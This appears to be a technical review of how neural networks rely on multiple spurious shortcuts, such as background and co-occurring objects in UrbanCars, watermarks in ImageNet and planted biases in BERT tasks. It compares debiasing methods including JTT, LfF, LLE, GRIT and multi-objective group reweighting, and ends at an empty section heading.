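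Training a whole network on stylised images gave mixed results. The stylised network had a larger carton gap than a standard network (52 points, compared with 40), but the watermark lowered its accuracy across all classes by less (17.3 points, compared with 26.6). On ImageNetV2, which has only ten carton images, the stylised network had the smaller carton gap (40 points, compared with 70). These results clearly show that style transfer does not remove the watermark shortcut, but they are weaker evidence that it strengthens the shortcut.

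On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues tested an augmentation that fills the area around the car with noise in some images and covers the car with grey in others. They counted it as amplifying the background shortcut because the background gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0 points. That increase is too small to mean much, and accuracy on images where both the background and the object are uncommon rose from 28.4% to 77.4%. Averaged over common and uncommon objects, the effect of the background fell from 37 to 18 points.

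### Hidden biases in text

Researchers have looked for the same effect in language tasks and in reward models, which score a language model's answers. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) planted two biases in each of six text-classification datasets, then corrected BERT for only one bias in each. Three tasks used pairs of number sequences, and three used pairs of sentences. In one number task, the model had to decide which sequence's first five numbers had the larger sum.

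The known bias was a particular token that appeared more often with one label, such as the number 1. The hidden bias was an overlap between the two sequences, such as the same last number in both. Ravichander and colleagues tested three corrections:

- Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the known bias already predicts correctly.
- Product of experts combines the model's predictions during training with those of a model that uses the known bias, so the main model gains little by learning that bias again.
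- Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less confident on examples with the known bias.

The table shows how often predictions agreed with the hidden bias, where 0.5 means the bias had no influence and 1 means the model always followed it.

| Task | Standard training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
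| Compare sums | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Test divisibility of sums | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commonsense pronouns | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden bias in all six tasks. The paper describes the increase as consistent, but confidence regularisation reduced reliance in three tasks. Confidence regularisation also removed less of the known bias in some tasks. On the commonsense task, predictions still matched the known bias 68% of the time after confidence regularisation, compared with 47% after reweighting.

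These results are stronger evidence of amplification than the single gaps on UrbanCars, because the measure averages over the values of the known bias. Still, under standard training the known bias determined nearly all the answers (up to 98.6% agreed with it), which left little room for the hidden bias to affect predictions, even if the model had already learned it.

BERT switched most completely from the known shortcut to the other on hard tasks that it had not learned. On the divisibility task, its accuracy without either bias was about 50%, the same as guessing, both before and after correction. When Ravichander and colleagues planted only the known bias and corrected for it, accuracy on that task stayed near 50%. Removing a shortcut cannot make a model use a core feature it is unable to learn.

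Reweighting can increase a model's reliance on a hidden bias even when the model has learned the task. On the logic task, BERT was 99.7% accurate on unbiased examples after reweighting, but when the hidden bias was present, it followed that bias more often than it had before reweighting. A test set without the hidden bias would not have shown this increase.

### Better scores without less bias

Researchers often take better results on a different dataset as evidence that a correction has removed a shortcut. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Think Twice* for models that find the answer to a question in a passage. They trained the models on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task, and studied seven possible biases, such as a preference for answers close to words from the question.

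For each bias, they split the SQuAD test questions into two groups, such as questions whose answers are near the question's words and questions whose answers are far from them. They then measured the difference in accuracy between the groups, using a cautious estimate to allow for chance. People also did worse on some groups, especially questions with long answers, so not every difference reflects a shortcut.

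Mikula and colleagues then corrected BERT for one bias at a time and tested it on three other question-answering datasets. Confidence regularisation improved the average score by 2.3 points. When it targeted the preference for nearby answers, the score on one dataset rose by 7.5 points even though the bias increased by 1.1 points. LearnedMixin, a version of product of experts, reduced its target biases the most but lowered the average score on the other datasets by 5.3 points.

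One explanation is that the datasets share biases. A model trained on TriviaQA, one of the three outside datasets, relied on all the biases identified in SQuAD more than the SQuAD model did. A model can therefore do well on an outside test by using the same shortcut, and a correction that removes the shortcut can lower its score.

The side effects on other biases were smaller than in Ravichander's planted datasets. Mikula and colleagues found that, in the case where each of the three methods reduced its target bias most, the other biases grew by only 0.3 to 0.6 points on average, and some shrank. For example, when LearnedMixin reduced reliance on similar wording in the question and answer by 2.6 points, the bias for answer length grew by 3.0 points, but the bias for named entities, such as people and places, shrank by 1.5.

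## Why do methods that infer the shortcut from training behaviour miss one of two?

When nobody has labelled a shortcut, a method can try to infer it from the mistakes a network makes early in training. Networks tend to learn easy cues first, so their early mistakes are often on images where an easy cue is misleading. This works fairly well with one shortcut. With two, the early mistakes mostly reflect whichever shortcut the network is using at that moment.

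### How one cue starves another

A linear classifier with two cues is enough to show how cues compete. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and suppose both cues always match it, with values *a*₁*y* and *a*₂*y*. The classifier gives each cue a weight and adds them up, so its margin in favour of the right answer is

*m* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂

Training with cross-entropy changes each weight at a rate proportional to *a* × *p*, where *p* = 1 / (1 + e^*m*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer. Both cues share *p*, so once either cue has made the classifier confident, *p* is small and neither weight changes much.

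If both weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio *a*₁ : *a*₂, so the cues contribute to the margin in the ratio *a*₁² : *a*₂². When the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the margin is 4.6. If the first cue is three times as large as the second, it supplies 4.14 of that margin and the second supplies 0.46. The second cue alone would give the right answer a probability of only 61%. Its weight is by then growing at a fiftieth of its original speed, although the cue predicts the label perfectly.

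This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that features present in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks, whose output is close to a linear function of their weights.

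Real shortcuts sometimes fail, and the examples where they fail still contribute to the gradient. In UrbanCars, 400 of the 8,000 training images have an uncommon background. A network that has learned only the background gets these wrong, so they dominate what it learns next. The object matches the car in 380 of the 400, so the network can correct most of these mistakes by learning the object as a second shortcut.

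### Which cue comes first

In one experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple shapes whose colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images where these cues predicted different labels, to see which cue each network relied on.

The networks relied on colour far more than on the other three cues. A simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer followed colour almost perfectly and did no better than chance on scale, shape and orientation. A ResNet also made some use of those three, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three kinds of network relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. The order hardly changed across ten random starting points.

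The dominant cues were also the simplest. Scimeca and colleagues measured simplicity by finding the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the images by each cue. It needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant cue. The networks could evidently have used scale before, but colour had been enough to predict the label.

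Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that a preferred cue might have. Predictivity is how often the cue matches the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability by making one cue's signal larger than the other's. Networks relied too heavily on an 85% predictive cue when its signal was 64 times as large as that of a 90% predictive cue, and this over-reliance was greater in deeper networks.

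Linear models showed almost no such bias, which limits how far the two-cue argument above applies. Both cues in that example were perfect, so the classifier could reduce its error indefinitely by using mostly the larger one. If the cues sometimes fail, ordinary logistic regression has a single best solution, and enlarging a cue gives it a smaller weight. The larger cue may be learned sooner, but it has no lasting advantage. Hermann and colleagues proved, using some approximations, that networks with one layer of ReLU units (a standard nonlinear unit) do have a lasting bias towards the more available cue.

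In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, covering parts of the background or removing its colour made a network better at recognising birds on misleading backgrounds. These results suggest that a network trained on UrbanCars should learn the background shortcut first. The background and object are equally predictive, but the background fills most of the image, while the square around the object covers only a sixteenth of it.

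The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4, rescales each update so that strong and weak directions receive equal steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared it with traditional stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. SGD learned the features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learned them together. When the digit and pixel indicated different labels, the SGD-trained network mostly followed the digit and the Muon-trained network mostly followed the pixel.

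When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images without it, because the digit was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was bright enough, SGD learned the pixel shortcut first and Muon did better.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that batch size matters too, with smaller batches reducing a network's reliance on colour in a coloured-digit task. Their theory predicts that training on all the data at once favours the shortcut and training on small batches favours the core feature. The theory covers only one shortcut and assumes that separate parts of the network already specialise in each feature. Still, both studies mean that the dataset alone doesn't determine which cue a network learns first, and the methods described next rely on that order.

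### Turning early mistakes into pseudo-labels

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Just Train Twice*, is the simplest of these methods:

1. Train a network in the standard way for *T* epochs (passes through the training data).
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set with *λ* copies of each listed example and one copy of every other.
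4. Train a new network on this set.

The list gives each training image a pseudo-label with two values, listed or not listed. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the water birds on land, the worst group under standard training. These birds made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. The particular images on the list hardly mattered, since replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

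JTT depends on validation labels too. When Liu and colleagues chose *T* and *λ* by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, lower than with standard training.

*Learning from Failure* (LfF), by Nam and colleagues (2020), trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that gives more influence to examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the first cue it learns. The second network gives each example the weight

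weight = *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂)

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the two networks' cross-entropy losses on that example. Suppose the second network gives the right answer a probability of 50%. If the first network gives it 95%, the weight is about 0.07, but if the first gives it only 5%, the weight is about 0.81. The pseudo-label is therefore a matter of degree, and it changes as training goes on.

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) also starts with a briefly trained network. It uses that network's errors to divide the examples into groups, then trains a second model to do well across those groups. DebiAN, introduced in the same paper as Multi-Color MNIST, trains a network to detect biases alongside the main network, so its pseudo-labels don't depend on one early stopping point.

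### On UrbanCars, the stopping point decides which cue gets corrected

Li and colleagues tested all four methods on UrbanCars and tracked what a network learned under standard training. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background on 82.6% of the validation images, the object on 60.6% and the car itself on 55.2%. Guessing would give 50% for each. After two epochs, its predictions matched the background and the object on roughly 71% of the images each, and the car on 63.4%.

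The table gives the published gaps for each method. The last two columns give the average effect of each cue on accuracy, calculated as in the comparison of methods with shortcut labels. The number after JTT and EIIL is how many epochs the first network trained for.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Average effect of background | Average effect of object |
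|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 37 | 33 |
| LfF | 97.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 | 29 | 36 |
| JTT, 1 | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 | 18 | 23 |
| JTT, 2 | 94.6 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 | 36 | 18 |
| EIIL, 1 | 95.5 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 | 13 | 34 |
| EIIL, 2 | 95.5 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 | 33 | 18 |
| DebiAN | 98.0 | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 | 37 | 33 |

JTT and EIIL shrink the background gap and enlarge the object gap after one epoch, but do the opposite after two. LfF behaves like the one-epoch versions, as expected of a method that exaggerates the first cue learned. DebiAN performs almost the same as standard training. Even these results relied on validation labels for both cues.

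Judging by the averages in the last two columns, these methods seem to leave the network's dependence on the second shortcut mostly unchanged rather than increase it. EIIL with one epoch reduced the background's average effect from 37 points to 13, while the object's stayed at about 33. JTT with two epochs nearly halved the object's average effect and barely changed the background's. JTT with one epoch reduced both averages, even though its object gap grew. Only LfF noticeably increased either average, and by less than three points.

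On ImageNet, all four methods increased the measured reliance on at least one cue, but most of the changes were tiny. The main exception was EIIL, with which the watermark lowered overall accuracy by 33.5 points, compared with 25.4 for standard training. But its carton gap shrank from 30 points to 24, so the larger fall may not come from confusing watermarked images with cartons. EIIL also lowered ordinary accuracy by almost five points.

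### Why one list cannot cover both causes

A method would need to give each combination of cues in UrbanCars the weight shown below so that neither cue predicts the car. The fourth column shows what JTT would list if its first network used only the background.

| Background | Object | Training images | On the list? | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 7,220 | No | 1 |
| Uncommon | Common | 380 | Yes | 19 |
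| Common | Uncommon | 380 | No | 19 |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | 20 | Yes | 361 |

The images in the third row could teach a network not to rely on the object, but the first network classifies them correctly because the background is helpful. The list therefore works like a set of labels for the background alone, and the object stays just as predictive as before, whatever the value of *λ*.

A first network that used both cues would not produce a complete list either. Suppose it uses the background and the object but nothing about the car. Among images where the two cues disagree, urban and country cars are equally common, so the network misclassifies exactly half of these images whichever cue it follows. Its list therefore contains 380 of the 760 images with one uncommon cue, and if it lists more of the images that expose one shortcut, it lists fewer that expose the other.

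An even split would still be useful. If the list held 190 images of each kind plus the 20 with both cues uncommon, then at JTT's setting of 100 copies per image, each cue would match the car in only about 55% of the new training set. The ideal first network for JTT would therefore rely on both shortcuts equally.

After two epochs, the network on UrbanCars seems close to that. Because the validation set is balanced, its accuracy for each value of a cue can be calculated from the match rates. After one epoch, it was right on about 88% of images with a common background and 23% of those with an uncommon one. For common and uncommon objects, the figures were about 66% and 45%. After two epochs, they were about 85% and 42% for either cue. If the network behaved similarly on the training images, its list would have contained nearly equal numbers of the two kinds of exception.

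This makes the second half of the reversal harder to explain than the first. Li and colleagues suggest that the errors after two epochs identify the object better, so JTT corrects for the object and amplifies the background, but the match rates don't show this. JTT may instead have weakened both cues in the training data, with the final network relying on the background again because it is more available. That would fit the averages, where the effect of the object fell sharply and the effect of the background hardly changed. The split could also have varied between runs. Counting the listed images in each group would help decide between these explanations.

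### A later stop, more reference models, repeated rounds

Training the first network for longer, the most obvious remedy, did not work on UrbanCars. Li and colleagues tried 40, 50 and 60 epochs because Liu and colleagues had found that JTT worked well on Waterbirds when the first network trained for 40 to 60. The background gap was between 14.8 and 15.8 points, the object gap between 10.7 and 11.0, and the joint gap between 67.9 and 70.5, all practically the same as for standard training. By that stage, the first network has probably fitted nearly all the training images, including the exceptions, so JTT has almost no errors to list.

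Adding a second reference model did no better. Li and colleagues extended LfF with another deliberately biased network, hoping the two would pick up different shortcuts. The resulting model had background, object and joint gaps of 15.6, 12.7 and 71.2 points, all slightly worse than with standard training. Scimeca and colleagues found that networks with different designs and random starting points tend to prefer the same cue, which suggests that a second network won't find a different one unless its training pushes it away from the first network's cue.

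A third remedy is to repeat the process, using the corrected network's errors to make a new list. Liu and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds by remaking the list at regular intervals while the final network trained. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they updated the list every 10 epochs, 72.1% every 20, 86.8% every 30 and 88.6% every 50, compared with 86.7% for a list that never changed. They conclude that keeping the list fixed is critical on this dataset, but the figures support only the narrower claim that frequent updates are harmful, since updating every 50 epochs gave the best result.

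There seem to be no published results for repeated rounds of JTT on a test set with two shortcuts. A simple version could keep switching between the two shortcuts. If the first round corrects for the background, the second list will mostly contain images with an uncommon object. Replacing the first list with the second returns the background exceptions to their normal weight, and the background becomes a good predictor again.

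Keeping the two lists separate would avoid this. Images on only one list could receive a weight of 19, and those on both 19 × 19 = 361, as in the table above. However, each list would have to isolate one shortcut, and after one epoch the network was already using both to some extent.

A different approach is to reduce gradient starvation directly, without guessing which examples are exceptions. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores:

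loss = cross-entropy + (*λ*/2) × (output score)²

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplified model, the penalty removes the coupling through which a strong feature hinders the learning of a weaker one. It also makes the network less likely to become extremely confident because of a single cue.

On UrbanCars, spectral decoupling left the background gap almost unchanged at 15.0 points but reduced the object gap to 3.6 and the joint gap to 36.1. Li and colleagues count it among the methods that correct only one shortcut well. By the average measure, though, both effects fell, the background's from 37 points to 24 and the object's from 33 to 13. Accuracy with both cues uncommon was 61.2%, higher than for any method in the earlier table. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer, with a much weaker penalty, and found almost no change.

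### A shallow model that picks up two biases in text

The evidence from language tasks is more encouraging. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a copy of BERT on a small random sample of the data (for MNLI, 2,000 examples for three epochs). They used this shallow model's predictions on the remaining examples to identify those that were probably easy because of a bias. They then trained the main model, giving more weight to examples where the shallow model was less confident in the right answer.

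To check that a model could learn a bias from a small sample, they added a code for one of the three answers to some MNLI hypotheses, and the code usually matched the right answer. A shallow model was 98% accurate on test examples with the right code and 8% accurate on those with a wrong code. Several passes through a small sample also made the model more confident than one pass through a larger sample, which helped to separate biased examples from the rest.

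They then combined the shallow model with the three corrections that Ravichander and colleagues later tested on hidden biases. On HANS, the test for the word-overlap shortcut, BERT's accuracy rose from 61.5% to between 67.7% and 68.6%. The same corrections reached 67.9% to 69.2% when word overlap was specified in advance, so the shallow model helped nearly as much as knowing the bias.

Utama and colleagues also tested whether their shallow models had learned more than one bias. They split the MNLI validation examples into easy and hard ones in two ways, first by whether a simple model that saw only word overlap could solve them, and then by whether a model that saw only the hypothesis could. Across the runs, the shallow models scored 79–85% on the easy examples and 56–59% on the hard ones in the overlap split, and 72–77% and 48–50% in the hypothesis-only split. One briefly trained model therefore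 seems to have captured both biases, although the hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons.

A method that captures both biases may not remove both from the main model. The UrbanCars network also relied on two cues after two epochs, with a larger difference in accuracy for each, but JTT substantially reduced reliance on only one of them. HANS can't be used to test this for text because it doesn't measure the hypothesis-only bias.

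Utama and colleagues also tested on four other datasets of premise-hypothesis pairs. With confidence regularisation, the shallow-model version beat ordinary BERT by 0.4 to 3.0 points on all four, while the version aimed at word overlap did better than BERT on two and slightly worse on the other two. They take this as a sign that addressing several biases at once makes a model more robust overall. They may be right, but, as with question answering, better scores on other datasets don't prove that any bias has shrunk.

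## How can several known shortcuts be removed together?

When the shortcuts are already known, researchers can target them directly instead of inferring them from a network's early mistakes. They can edit the training images, supply pairs of images that differ in only one cue, label the shortcuts in every example, or build a model that uses only the shortcuts. Each approach has reduced reliance on two or more shortcuts at once, though corrections that work separately can interfere with each other when combined.

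### A separate final layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues designed Last Layer Ensemble (LLE) for people who can list the shortcuts and edit each one in an image, but who have no shortcut labels for the training set. It has five steps:

1. For each shortcut, make altered copies of the training images in which that cue no longer matches the class as it usually does.
2. Pass all the images through a shared feature extractor, which is the whole network except its final layer.
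3. Train one final layer on the unaltered images and a separate one on each kind of altered image.
4. Train another classifier, the shift classifier, to recognise which alteration an image shows, if any.
5. For a test image, add up the scores from the final layers, weighting each by the probability that the shift classifier gives to its alteration.

If *s_d*(*y*) is the score for class *y* from the layer trained on alteration *d*, then

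score(*y*) = Σ over *d* of P(*d* | image) × *s_d*(*y*)

On UrbanCars, the researchers used the dataset's masks to cut out the car and the smaller object, and filled the holes with repeated pieces of the background. They then pasted cars onto backgrounds from the other class, or beside objects from the other class. LLE reached 96.7% in-distribution accuracy, with a background gap of 2.1 points, an object gap of 2.7 and a joint gap of 5.9. When both cues were uncommon, its accuracy was therefore 90.8%, compared with 28.4% for standard training. Each cue now changed accuracy by only about three points, averaged as before over both values of the other cue.

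These edits reverse a cue instead of just making it uninformative. A background taken from the other class disagrees with the car 95% of the time, so the layer trained on those images could learn a reversed shortcut, in which a forest suggests an urban car. The object still matches the car as usual in the same images. The method probably works anyway because all three layers train the same feature extractor, and the car's shape is the only cue that predicts the class in the same way for all of them. An ablation (a test with one part of the method removed or changed) supports this. When Li and colleagues froze the feature extractor and trained only the final layers, the joint gap was 43.3 points. Most of the method's success on UrbanCars therefore seems to come from retraining the feature extractor rather than from the final layers.

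### Why one layer for everything does worse

A simpler method would train a single final layer on all the altered images together. Li and colleagues expected the alterations to conflict, since repainting a photograph can make a watermark stand out more. They tested this on ImageNet with a frozen ResNet-50. The alterations were style transfer, replaced backgrounds, and randomly placed Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the other results in percentage points.

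| Final layer | Accuracy | Fall with watermark | Carton gap | Fall on stylised images | Fall on ImageNet-R | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4 | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| One layer for all alterations | 76.0 | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| Separate layers, equal weights | 75.8 | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 4.8 |
| LLE | 76.3 | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.8 |

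The single layer handled watermarks almost as well as LLE but made little difference to backgrounds or stylised images. Separate layers with equal weights weren't enough either. The three layers trained without added watermarks could outweigh the one trained with them, and the carton gap was larger than with standard training. The shift classifier prevents this by giving the right layer most of the weight.

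That design works best when the test images resemble the training alterations. The stylised test images are made with the same style-transfer technique as those alterations, and the watermark test prints Chinese characters across the picture, as the training alterations do. ImageNet-R is a better check on texture because its drawings and embroidery don't come from an editing program. On ImageNet-R, LLE improved on standard training by only 1.3 points and did worse than the single layer, possibly because the shift classifier favours the wrong layer for images unlike those it was trained on.

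LLE also improved all five measures when Li and colleagues added it to MAE, the network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. With the smaller of two MAE versions, the carton gap fell from 24 points to 6 and accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. But accuracy still fell by 58.8 points on stylised images, so LLE may leave even a shortcut on the list largely uncorrected.

The method's main drawback is the work of editing the images. UrbanCars comes with masks, but editing ImageNet required a segmentation model, a style-transfer model and a watermark generator. Someone also had to discover the watermark before anyone could write the generator.

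### Pairs that differ in one cue

GRIT, from Bai and colleagues, also needs edited examples, but it uses them to find out which parts of a network's internal representation to discard. Each pair shows the same car with one cue changed. Let φ(*x*) be the list of numbers that a frozen network produces for image *x*. For *k* pairs, GRIT calculates the differences and their covariance:

δ_j = φ(*x_j*) − φ(*x_j*′)

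*C* = (1/*k*) Σ δ_j δ_jᵀ

The leading eigenvectors of *C* are the directions in which the pairs differ most. GRIT removes the first *r* of them from every image's representation, then trains an ordinary linear classifier on what is left. Prediction consistency, a more familiar use of pairs, penalises a classifier for giving the two images different scores. This penalty covers every direction in which the pairs differ, including accidental ones, while GRIT removes only the top *r*.

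For UrbanCars, Bai and colleagues used CLIP features, which have 512 numbers per image, and divided a fixed total of 256 pairs between pairs with different backgrounds and pairs with different objects. The table shows GRIT's accuracy in per cent. They chose the settings by worst-group validation accuracy for every column except the last, for which they used validation accuracy weighted to match the training data.

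| Background pairs | Object pairs | Only background uncommon | Only object uncommon | Both uncommon | Worst group | Worst group, other selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.4 | 76.0 | 28.5 | 20.4 | 15.3 |
| 256 | 0 | 88.5 | 68.4 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 49.3 |
| 128 | 128 | 79.1 | 85.1 | 74.8 | 71.9 | 51.7 |
| 114 | 142 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 52.0 |
| 54 | 202 | 73.7 | 87.5 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 42.8 |
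| 0 | 256 | 53.9 | 94.1 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Dividing the pairs about equally worked best. Equal numbers don't give the two cues equal influence on *C*, because changing the background moves the representation much further than changing the object (an average squared difference of 61.0 versus 16.2). The division with 202 object pairs roughly equalises the totals, yet it did worse than the equal split. One likely reason is that this CLIP classifier already depends more on backgrounds, so a shortage of background pairs hurts it more.

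The two cues also overlap in the representation. Capturing 90% of the variation took 151 directions for background pairs and 166 for object pairs, and the leading directions of the two sets overlapped strongly. Removing a direction for one cue may therefore affect the other or discard information about the car.

Much of the benefit of mixing pairs depends on the validation labels. The equal split beat background pairs alone by 15.2 points with worst-group selection, but by only 2.4 with the other selection rule. More pairs also help, and with 2,048 of each kind, worst-group accuracy reached 77.4% under worst-group selection. With the equal split of 256 pairs, prediction consistency came fairly close to GRIT, at 68.3%, so the pairs themselves seem to matter more than the method that uses them.

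### Groups as competing objectives

When every training image has labels for both shortcuts, the obvious approach is to improve the worst group, as gDRO does. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* that the group in which every cue is uncommon is so small that a network soon memorises it. gDRO then shifts weight away from this group because its training loss is low, even though the network still does badly on new images of that kind.

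The method first merges the classes, so that two shortcuts give four groups instead of eight. For example, one group contains all the images with both cues common, regardless of class. The method then treats each group's loss *L_g* as a separate objective. A network that learns a background shortcut improves on some groups and gets worse on others, while one that learns the core feature can improve on all of them.

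The method updates the network to reduce Σ *w_g L_g*, where the weights *w_g* are positive and sum to one. At regular intervals it also updates the weights to reduce

Σ *w_g L_g* + λ ‖Σ *w_g* ∇*L_g*‖²

The second term measures the size of the combined gradient, and λ grows during training. For example, suppose images with a common background push the network 1 unit towards relying on the car and 3 units towards relying on the background. Images with an uncommon background also push it 1 unit towards the car, but 3 units away from the background. If the two groups are weighted 95 to 5, as in the training data, the combined push is 1 unit towards the car and 2.7 towards the background. Equal weights make the combined gradient as small as possible, because the background pushes cancel and only the push towards the car remains.

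If the network has partly memorised the second group, that group's gradient might shrink to a third of its previous size. Choosing the weights that make the combined gradient as small as possible then gives the group 77% of the weight, whereas gDRO would give it less weight than before because its loss is low.

Reducing the first term, Σ *w_g L_g*, by changing the weights favours groups with low training loss, the opposite of what gDRO does. This helps only if the neglected group has a low loss because the network has memorised it. In the researchers' ablation, this term alone did worse than fixed equal weights (77.3% compared with 79.2%, averaged over groups). The gradient term alone reached 82.3% and the full method 82.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the gradient term.

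Those scores come from MultiCelebA, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues made from unedited photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to recognise high cheekbones, and the shortcuts are gender and age. They selected training images so that 95.3% of the people with high cheekbones are women and 95.3% are young. Men and older people each make up the same share of the other class. Only 150 of about 67,000 training images show someone whose gender and age are both uncommon for their class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with results on UrbanCars for comparison.

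| Method | MultiCelebA, both uncommon | MultiCelebA, average of four groups | UrbanCars, in-distribution | UrbanCars, both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.0 | 63.8 | 97.6 | 28.4 |
| gDRO | 74.6 | 78.4 | 91.6 | 75.2 |
| Fixed weights by group size | 78.7 | 79.4 | 93.4 | 80.0 |
| Multi-objective | 82.6 | 82.9 | 91.8 | 87.6 |

Fixed weights beat gDRO on both datasets, as one would expect if gDRO neglects the smallest group. On UrbanCars, the multi-objective method had a smaller joint gap than LLE (4.2 points versus 5.9), but LLE was more accurate both in-distribution and when both cues were uncommon. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) also uses gradients from all groups instead of concentrating on the worst one.

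### Combining corrections for text

In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tried to correct BERT for three biases at once: word overlap, clues in the hypothesis alone, and the lengths of the two sentences. They used one deliberately limited model per bias, taking the word-overlap model from earlier work and training the other two themselves. Reweighting multiplies each example's influence on BERT by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability such a model assigns to the right answer.

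They combined the corrections in three ways: multiplying the three weights, putting all three limited models into a product of experts, and training three separately reweighted BERTs and combining their predictions. The table shows percentage accuracy on tests for each bias and on ordinary MNLI examples.

| Correction | HANS (word overlap) | Hypothesis clues misleading | Length mismatch | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
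| None | 63.8 | 72.2 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| Reweighting for overlap | 69.2 | 70.9 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| Reweighting for hypothesis clues | 65.7 | 72.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Reweighting for length | 56.9 | 72.6 | 82.6 | 80.3 |
| All three, weights multiplied | 54.6 | 71.9 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| All three, product of experts | 61.5 | 71.3 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Three separately corrected models | 72.5 | 72.6 | 83.1 | 84.5 |

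With multiplied weights, BERT did worse on HANS than with no correction, even though one of the three corrections was meant for that test. Combining separate models worked best. The product of experts did badly on these tests but did best on one with synonyms and antonyms, where it raised accuracy from 85.6% to 88.4%.

Multiplying the weights can work if the cues are independent. In UrbanCars, a limited model for each cue would give a weight of 0.05 to images where the cue is common and 0.95 to images where it is uncommon. Their products have exactly the ratio of 1 to 19 to 361 that balances the dataset. But word overlap, sentence length and hypothesis clues probably aren't independent. Multiplication also concentrates the weight on a few examples. By the earlier formula, the 8,000 UrbanCars images would have an effective sample size of only about 289.

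The length correction may be the main problem, because it lowered HANS accuracy by 6.9 points on its own. Liu and colleagues don't explain that drop, and they tested only combinations of all three corrections. Leaving out the length correction would show whether the other two can be combined in one model. Their best combination also averages three models, which can improve accuracy without removing any bias. In a separate experiment, however, averaging three copies of a larger model lowered its HANS accuracy from 79.6% to 77.5%, so averaging alone doesn't obviously explain the gain.

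No later study seems to repeat this comparison. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) tested three debiasing methods on word overlap and on the reverse bias, which is a different question from how to combine corrections. The experiments with planted biases described earlier support the general concern, because reweighting for one bias in text increased reliance on another.

Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, treated word overlap and words that suggest a contradiction as one kind of bias, so they didn't have to combine separate corrections. A model that ignores word order can detect both. They trained such a model alongside the main one and forced the main model's features to be orthogonal to those of the order-blind model. This worked better than adding training data, which did not fully remove the biases. The method requires only a description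 of the kind of bias, but it wouldn't cover a bias that depends on word order.

### A shortcut left off the list

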